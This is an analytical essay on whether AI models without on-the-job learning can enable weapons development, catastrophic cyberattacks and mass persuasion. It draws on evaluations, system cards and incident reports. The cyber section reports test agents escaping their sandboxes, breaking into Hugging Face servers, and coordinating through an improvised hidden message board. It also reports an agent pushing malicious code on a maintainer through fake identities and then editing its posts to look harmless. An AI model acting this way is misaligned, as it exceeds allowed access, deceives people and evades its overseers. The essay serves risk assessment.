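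For trained scientists, more of the evidence comes from planning exercises than from laboratory work. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Its system card, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to produce research plans. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

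Mythos 5.2 searched the literature and ran calculations well, but its judgement was weak. It overrated how new ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. People often acquire this sort of judgement by watching their own ideas fail, so a model that learned on the job might improve at it. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

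The CB-2 threshold is also high. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the newer wording requires a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. But a model could save a moderately resourced team months of work without replacing any of its members. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than before, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if they had it without safeguards. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable, with biology safeguards, and gives the Mythos version to vetted organisations.

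Trained people do seek this kind of help. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The users included state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong 2026). The cases don't show how much difference Claude made, or whether anyone intended an attack. There is little evidence from laboratory experiments either. The METR post calls for trials with experts but says they would probably be much harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

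Specialised software may matter more to trained users than conversation with a model. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on biological design programs and found that the agents could manage the first steps of using them. A scientist who knows what to ask for might therefore no longer need a computational specialist on the team, but would still need to test the results in a laboratory. In ordinary research, too, AI helps less with laboratory work than with other tasks, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

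States probably need AI less than anyone else to make known weapons, since several made them long before AI existed. It could still help them work faster or with fewer specialists. The failures at Stepnogorsk came from gaps in local experience, and a modern programme could give every technician access to a model. But the staff would still have to run the experiments and do the learning themselves.

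### What would a learning adviser add?

Learning on the job might add little for one person working on one project. A useful adviser should remember that the cells died on Tuesday and what the user changed on Wednesday, but a frozen model can do this with notes or a long enough context window. The heaviest AI user in the 2025 trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would fit in the largest context windows. The user can also remember things.

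Pooling lessons across many users is a better reason to want an adviser that learns. In the trial, each novice worked independently, so a model could give the next person the same bad advice about DNA that it had given the last. A model that learned from all of them might have detected that a certain choice kept failing and warned the others. It would need information about why the attempts failed. Beginners' reports are often vague, but laboratory test results could provide some of that information.

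Would-be attackers are too few and too secretive to teach a model much about weapons. A model that learns on the job would learn mostly from legitimate laboratories, where many biologists run into the same practical problems. Jia and colleagues distinguish physical skill from expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't. If the model were widely used, it could collect much of this judgement, including tricks that never appear in journals, and pass it on to anyone who asked. It might also learn dangerous material that its developer had filtered out of the training data.

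Retraining a model between releases brings some of the benefit of learning on the job, but more slowly. A weapons project can also take months or years, so the attacker may be able to wait. An attacker who runs a private copy of a freely available model to avoid detection would miss the lessons pooled by a company's service, whether that service's model learns on the job or is retrained between releases.

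### The five questions

For a known weapon, the answers to the five questions mostly count against the sceptic. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the training data, although some skills can't be adequately written down. The person using the model can do the learning, and notes can hold the history of a single project. The attacker can try again after a failure in production, but this takes time and materials, and they can't count on a second chance at delivery. The opponents are suppliers, inspectors and police, who may force the attacker to stop or move, and the attacker rather than the model has to respond.

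Freezing a model's weights does little to stop it from advising someone on a known biological or chemical weapon. The difficulty of the lab work is a greater barrier, and it would remain even if the model could learn. The effect of freezing the weights is less clear for novel weapons, which depend on expert judgement that current models lack and people normally gain through years of experience. A model could acquire that judgement by learning on the job, but developers could also train it into the next release.

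## Could frozen agents carry out catastrophic cyberattacks?

Someone who makes a weapon with a model's advice still does the physical work and can learn from it. A cyberattack happens on computers, so an AI agent can do most of the work itself, and there may be no person to learn from its failures. Frozen weights might therefore limit cyberattacks more than they limit weapon-making. But current models are best at software, and in 2026 several of them broke into real companies' systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

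### What each stage requires

Most intrusions go through the same broad stages. The attacker studies the target, gets into one computer, spreads to more valuable ones, avoids detection for as long as the job takes, and finally steals, locks or destroys something.

An agent can do much of the work in the first three stages with skills it learned in training. It has never seen the target network, but its training text described many similar ones, and it can explore the network and keep notes. Avoiding detection is different because defenders may change what they do during the attack, and the agent can respond to an alarm only if it finds out about it. What the last stage requires depends on the attack's goal. Copying files takes no new skill, but damaging a power station requires knowing how that particular station works, and the details may not be written down anywhere the agent can read.

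In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that covered most of these stages. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People made four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from studying a target to attacking it. Claude kept records of its progress, so it could pick up an operation days later without any change to its weights.

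The model also made mistakes that a human spy would probably learn to avoid, sometimes reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for outsiders to check the account. Stronger evidence comes from 2026, when models did much more with much less help.

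### Finding flaws that nobody knew about

A zero-day is a software flaw that the program's makers don't yet know about, so they have had no days to fix it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to organisations that maintain important software.

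Finding flaws in software requires little learning on the job. The code doesn't change while the agent reads it, and the agent can run the program to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Each flaw is new, but most belong to familiar kinds.

OpenAI's models are also very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports an average success rate of 100% on these tasks for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. We would expect a large gain in exploiting flaws and almost none in evasion if evasion depends on something besides knowledge of software, though two models on one company's tests are limited evidence.

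### Whole attacks on simulated networks

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, so Britain's AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must carry out an attack from start to finish without human help.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range simulated a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power that each agent could use. If *C* is the budget in tokens, the number of steps completed is roughly

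*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*,

so every tenfold increase in the budget adds the same number of steps, *b*. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the trend showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker can buy this improvement without knowing anything about hacking, but each further *b* steps cost ten times as much as the last. In another set of tests, AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solvable only with larger budgets, and that newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

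Newer models improved results more than larger token budgets did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, which AISI calls The Last Ones. According to MindStudio, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. By the coverage formula, nine independent attempts at a 30% success rate give a 96% chance of at least one success, although a real defender might well notice the attack before the ninth attempt.

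The Last Ones was weakly defended and contained a route that AISI had planted for models to find. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route, and expected it to last. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, both succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

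| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher.

AISI was struck that the two models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. By the end of a run, an agent had learned a good deal about the network that nobody had told it, through in-context adaptation alone.

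The range had automated defences but no security staff watching it, so the result is not evidence that a model could hide from people or keep its access while they tried to remove it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, but their success rate could still be lower against a company with an alert security team.

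OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. A model can reach this level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating. None of the criteria requires the model to improve from one attack to the next.

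### Quick answers and many targets

A hacker usually finds out within seconds whether an attempt has worked. The program crashes, returns an error or lets the hacker in, and the error message often gives the reason. Attempts take very little effort or money, and the hacker can make many of them unnoticed on a private copy of the software. The staff at the Stepnogorsk anthrax factory, by contrast, needed years to find out what their instructions had left out.

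An attacker sees at once that a login has worked, but can't easily tell whether it has been detected, because a defender who notices may quietly watch instead of reacting. This lack of feedback could be one reason why models are so much better at breaking in than at staying hidden, and it would also make it hard for a model that learned on the job to get better at staying hidden.

An agent can also use the same fixed skill against many targets, without improving between attacks. Suppose *N* organisations run a program with a serious flaw, a share *u* of them have not installed the fix, and an agent succeeds against each of those with probability *p*. The expected number of victims is *N* × *u* × *p*. With 50,000 organisations, 10% of them unpatched, and a 20% success rate, the expected number is 1,000.

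Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had shown "a marked rise" since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and more numerous, but the NCSC thought they gave a typical attacker no ability that he could not have had without them. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

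### Two tests that reached real systems

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic methods. Two of these incidents are the best public evidence of how frozen agents behave when they face real people.

The first began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks in July escaped their isolated environments and looked for the answers elsewhere. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on 41 of its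 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

These were tests rather than training runs, so the agents' weights would have stayed the same. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they improvised a message board inside one of its internal services. They used it to post discoveries, divide up the work and continue where others had stopped. The board was in effect an external memory for the frozen models. OpenAI wiped it in early July while repairing the service, without realising how important the board was. The day the service came back, the agents set up a new board and regained access to the internet.

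The agents had learned the habits behind this behaviour in training, and they picked up the particulars from the message board during the test. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating.

Agents also picked up a mistake from the board. Most of them already had the correct answers but had read online that the grader would check how they found them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not. Because of this belief, agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days without raising their scores. They could adapt to a blocked route because they saw it fail, but they got no signal that they had already finished.

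Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through an alert system that uses AI to separate real signals from noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told the police, still without knowing whose agents were responsible. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the staff from using them to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

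OpenAI's own monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident. An earlier alert came on 27 June, but Axios reports that the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later locked away the research model's weights and paused some of its training. It had not been running its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests, and it found that the system would have caught the agents more than a day before they reached Hugging Face.

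The second incident happened at AISI later that month. AISI had tested seven models on a cyber challenge in a total of 122 runs, with internet access and without the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

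The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A frozen model therefore adjusted to an opponent within a single session, which sceptics doubt such models can do. But the agent still failed, and one wary maintainer is a small sample. AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". The agent also left accounts and instructions on a public website, where later agents found and used them, so what it learned in one session remained available afterwards, as happened at OpenAI.

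AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop an agent as it acts.

A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Clear instructions can make a large difference, at least with another model. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Incidents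 on this scale also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four cases of Claude getting into outside systems, all in tests built by one partner. This is somewhat reassuring about accidents, but a criminal would instruct the agent to attack.

### Patches, alarms and proofs

The WannaCry worm of 2017 relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Computers with the fix were immune because the worm had no other way in. Patching is therefore an excellent defence against a fixed attack, but a weaker one against a frozen model, which has the skill to look for another flaw.

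Still, a frozen model could run out of flaws it can find, because defenders with the same model can search first and fix what they find. If a flaw has a 1% chance of turning up in each search, 300 searches will very probably find it. But suppose the program also has 1,000 obscure flaws, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up in any one search. The defenders' 300 searches will find about 30 of them. An attacker who then makes 300 searches will find about 29 of the rest, and may need only one. Defenders can remove the easy flaws, but removing the obscure ones would take far more searches, and programmers keep adding new code.

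Defenders are finding many flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said at the beginning of November 2026 that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. But a fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can learn from a published fix that unpatched computers have a weakness. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to patch within hours. Many hospitals and factories will struggle to follow this advice because they run old equipment that they can't easily switch off.

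Models can also find weaknesses specific to one organisation. When AISI had several models examine its own systems, each found something worth fixing. One weakness involved five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. But Martin reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent breaks something, whereas a hospital can hardly let one reconfigure its network unsupervised.

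Proofs offer stronger protection than patches. A patch removes one flaw, but a proof can rule out every flaw of a certain kind, including undiscovered ones, so it works equally well against an attacker that learns. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Verifying a single operating system kernel once took 20 person-years. Each proof still covers only a stated property, sometimes only for inputs up to a set size, and proofs about libraries don't stop employees from giving away passwords.

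### From a costly attack to a catastrophic one

A cyberattack would be catastrophic if it caused deaths on a very large scale, or cut off power, water or medical care for longer than people could manage without it. Attacks can do a lot of damage without being catastrophic. The NotPetya malware, released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, but the companies it hit rebuilt their systems. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand.

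To do lasting damage to infrastructure, an attacker would have to reach the machines that run physical equipment, not just a company's network. They would also have to understand the equipment well enough to ruin it rather than merely stop it, and defeat protective devices designed to work independently. They would have to do this in many places before operators disconnected their systems, and destroy things that take months to replace. The Stuxnet attack, discovered in 2010, is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but Iran replaced them and carried on. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of that one plant and reportedly rehearsed on real centrifuges.

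Learning matters more for attacks like this because much of what an attacker needs to know about a plant is unpublished, every plant is different, and a failed attempt may lead the operators to cut the connection. However, a state could have its engineers and spies do the learning, and could build a replica for a frozen agent to practise on. There is little direct evidence on models. On AISI's industrial control range, the best models up to February 2026 completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average. The models that solved Zero Energy are far stronger, so that limit may no longer apply. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

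A catastrophe could also come from many ordinary attacks at once, which suits a frozen agent better because it can reuse the same skills. Organisations that recover quickly usually have help from specialists, suppliers and neighbours whose own systems still work. If agents locked the computers of most of a country's hospitals, pharmacies and food distributors in the same week, there might not be enough help for all of them. The closest precedent, WannaCry, is fairly reassuring because England's health service ended its emergency response after a week, even though the attack affected about a third of its hospital trusts. But an agent that could find new ways in would be harder to stop than WannaCry, which was a single program with an off switch that a researcher found within hours.

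### Verdict on the five questions

An agent has most of the knowledge it needs to break into a network, from training or from looking at the network itself, but it may lack the knowledge needed to wreck a particular power plant. Retraining can provide much of the learning, since OpenAI's models went from never solving Zero Energy to solving it every time within a few months. An agent loses little when an attempt fails and can easily tell when one succeeds, except when it is trying to stay hidden. Many victims won't change their defences in time to make a difference. The main uncertainty is how agents would fare against those that do, because AISI's hardest range had no human defenders, and in the two real incidents people eventually stopped the agents. Frozen agents can also store the experience involved, which was less than a day of work for a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy and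 weeks of shared notes in the Hugging Face incident.

Frozen weights therefore give almost no protection against costly attacks, including some that use new flaws. They may give some protection against a long campaign that must outlast alert defenders or destroy physical equipment. Even then, a well-resourced attacker could supply much of the learning the agent lacks.

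## Could models that do not learn sway opinion on a mass scale?

Persuasion would be hard to learn even for a model that could learn on the job, because it would get little feedback. While a hacker finds out within seconds whether a password works, a chatbot that argues for a candidate may never get evidence of whether it succeeded, because it isn't shown how anyone votes.

What a chatbot could gain from learning on the job depends on the kind of persuasion. In a single conversation, it has a few minutes with a stranger. In a long relationship, it talks to the same person for months and may win their trust. An influence campaign tries to shift a whole population's opinion through many messages or accounts, and the people running it can change their methods as they go.

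### Ten minutes with a stranger

A frozen model can read each reply and adjust its next argument, so within a single conversation it can already do most of the adapting that would help it. The largest experiments on such conversations are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In them, 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group.

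The average effect was 9.4 points. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to fill the conversation with facts added 2.3 points over telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The choice of further training mattered more than either. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat its August 2024 version by 3.5 points, though the two were thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that all the techniques combined would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first.

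The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than the older version's. But lying doesn't seem to be what made it persuasive, because a model told to use made-up information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't told to. The models persuaded people by making many claims, and the more claims they made, the more of them tended to be wrong.

Information about the participant, such as age, party and reasons for holding a view, added only 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, but in the British experiments a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

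Effects on candidate choice are smaller. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Three rounds of messages moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is still more than political advertising usually achieves. The shifts were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American, and reached double digits when the subject was a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

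If practice greatly improved persuasion, experienced people should have an advantage over a model that has never learned from a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Despite their practice, the canvassers did about as well as amateurs selected through an online persuasion contest.

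The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said instead. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. But the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

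So the model's advantage came from how much it could say, and people who had the chance to learn from experience gained little by it. Eight hours is a short time, though, and the canvassers had spent their careers raising money rather than debating policy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies found models no better than human persuaders, and attributes much of the variation in results to context.

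### Coming back for more

The effects fade over the following months. In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their comparison of AI and human persuaders, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

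Anyone who wants a lasting change may therefore have to keep talking to the same people, which could make them more trusting or more wary. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), gives some evidence that they become more wary. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz for money. Most of them chatted during the quiz with a persuader, which was either a person paid for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

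Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and followed the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. But Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question, which leaves roughly 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's efforts, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time on later questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders saw no such drop in compliance, but they didn't improve with practice either.

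A persuader who noticed this loss of trust might decide to lie less. A frozen model could do the same if it kept a record of the earlier rounds, and a personal assistant with stored notes can keep one for months. It is less clear that the model could use the record well. Few written sources describe in detail how to win someone over across a year, and the result of each choice takes a long time to appear. A model that learned from millions of such relationships might discover methods that notes about a single user would not reveal. Learning on the job could add the most here, but the evidence is also thinnest here. A quiz in one sitting is weak evidence about a long relationship, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

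### Learning on the model's behalf

A campaign doesn't need a model that learns, because its staff can do the learning. The model writes several versions of a message, and the staff show them to different groups, keep the version that works best, rewrite the prompt to ask for more like it, and repeat the process.

Hackenburg and colleagues built an automatic version of this. They trained a separate scoring model on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured the change of opinion, so that it could predict how persuasive a reply would be. In new conversations, the talking model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. The talking model's weights stayed the same. The persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, enough to match the older GPT-4o.

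They also changed the talking models' weights by training them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This was the closest the experiments came to a model learning from past success. It added only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant and was less than the gain from choosing among a fixed model's drafts.

A simple model shows how far such choosing can go. Suppose the drafts vary in persuasiveness with standard deviation *σ*, the scores have a correlation of *ρ* with the true effects, and both follow a normal distribution. Sending the best-scoring of *k* drafts then improves the average reply by

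*ρσm*<sub>*k*</sub>,

where *m*<sub>*k*</sub> is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so the extra eight drafts add only 15% to the gain. The gain is also small if the drafts are all much alike. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as the reason why the leading models gained only 0.6 points on average.

Campaigns outside the laboratory have to learn from noisier data. Suppose 10% of the people who see a message sign up, and a new version would raise this to 11%. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* between two rates near *p* takes about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people per version, or about 15,000 here. A national party can reach that many people in an afternoon, but a covert operation with a few hundred followers can't. A model that learned on the job would have the same problem, and if nobody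 saw the operation, it would have no data to learn from.

An operator who tunes prompts with opinion surveys could also end up with the wrong prompt for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which models urged participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

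There may be little to learn in any case. All eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is getting people to engage at all.

Companies have already started to collect data on what voters want. *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* (KSL) describes Convos, which sends mass texts inviting voters to chat with a bot trained on a candidate's website and past remarks. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that such bots talk with thousands of people at once and record what each of them wants from a representative. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) adds that data from the 2026 elections will help companies aim future ads at very narrow audiences. The companies, rather than the models, do this learning between campaigns.

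### Crowds of invented people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the most prominent warning about AI influence campaigns. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they post, adapt to people's reactions as they happen, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms. Most of the harms it describes do not require learning on the job, although the definition seems to.

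One way to sway opinion is to fake a consensus. People take their cue from what others seem to think, so a thousand invented neighbours who agree with one another may convince more people than a good argument would. The model needs a stored profile for each persona and a record of what it has said, but it doesn't need to learn from experience. Harassment requires even less, because an agent can tailor abuse to a victim's replies within a single session.

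Another harm relies on somebody else's model learning. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which publishes duplicate articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think the articles are meant to be collected by the software that gathers training text, so that the network's claims enter the weights of future models. Freezing a model keeps these claims out only until the next release, and a model that can search the web may repeat them sooner. On 20 October 2026, a fake video appeared accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

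Adaptation matters more for two other abilities. Swarms might run millions of small experiments and spread the winning messages at machine speed. Ordinary software can record the results and pass them to frozen agents, although the experiments still need an audience and a sensible measure of success. Swarms would also have to evade platforms that look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. Frozen weights could be a weakness here, because copies of one model share habits that a platform can learn to spot. The operator can respond with new prompts or a different model, or keep trying. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, points out in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that someone can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past moderation.

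The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that frozen models can divide up work and share discoveries through a message board. It is less clear whether anyone runs political swarms this way. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components are emerging, but that no one has proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It also warns against counting every flood of AI-written posts as a swarm.

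### The trouble with being heard

Sceptics have a good argument that most propaganda reaches hardly anyone who might change their mind, and this argument doesn't depend on whether a model learns. During the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that human staff made it slow and expensive. AI removes those limits on production, but it doesn't increase the time people are willing to spend reading about politics.

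If a campaign gets a share *r* of the population into conversations that shift opinion by an average of *e* points, the population's average opinion moves by *re* points, assuming that nobody passes the arguments on. With 2% of the population and the 12.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, that is about a quarter of a point, falling to 0.04 points ten months later. Their participants were in a paid study and talked for a median of 14 minutes, which is more time than most people would give to an unexpected text message.

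People's wariness of a model may reduce the effect further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at correcting economic misconceptions when people had reason to see it as politically biased. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

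The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test since these experiments. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections, according to Xinhua. The ads don't seem to have had much effect. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. Talarico won despite being among the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes. One set of AI ads about him had appeared on Facebook screens roughly 1.4 million times by late June, according to PolitiFact.

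Talarico's victory doesn't prove that the ads had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. Most of the ads were videos, and viewers can't argue with a video as they can with a chatbot, so the ads are weak evidence about chatbots. After the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remain.

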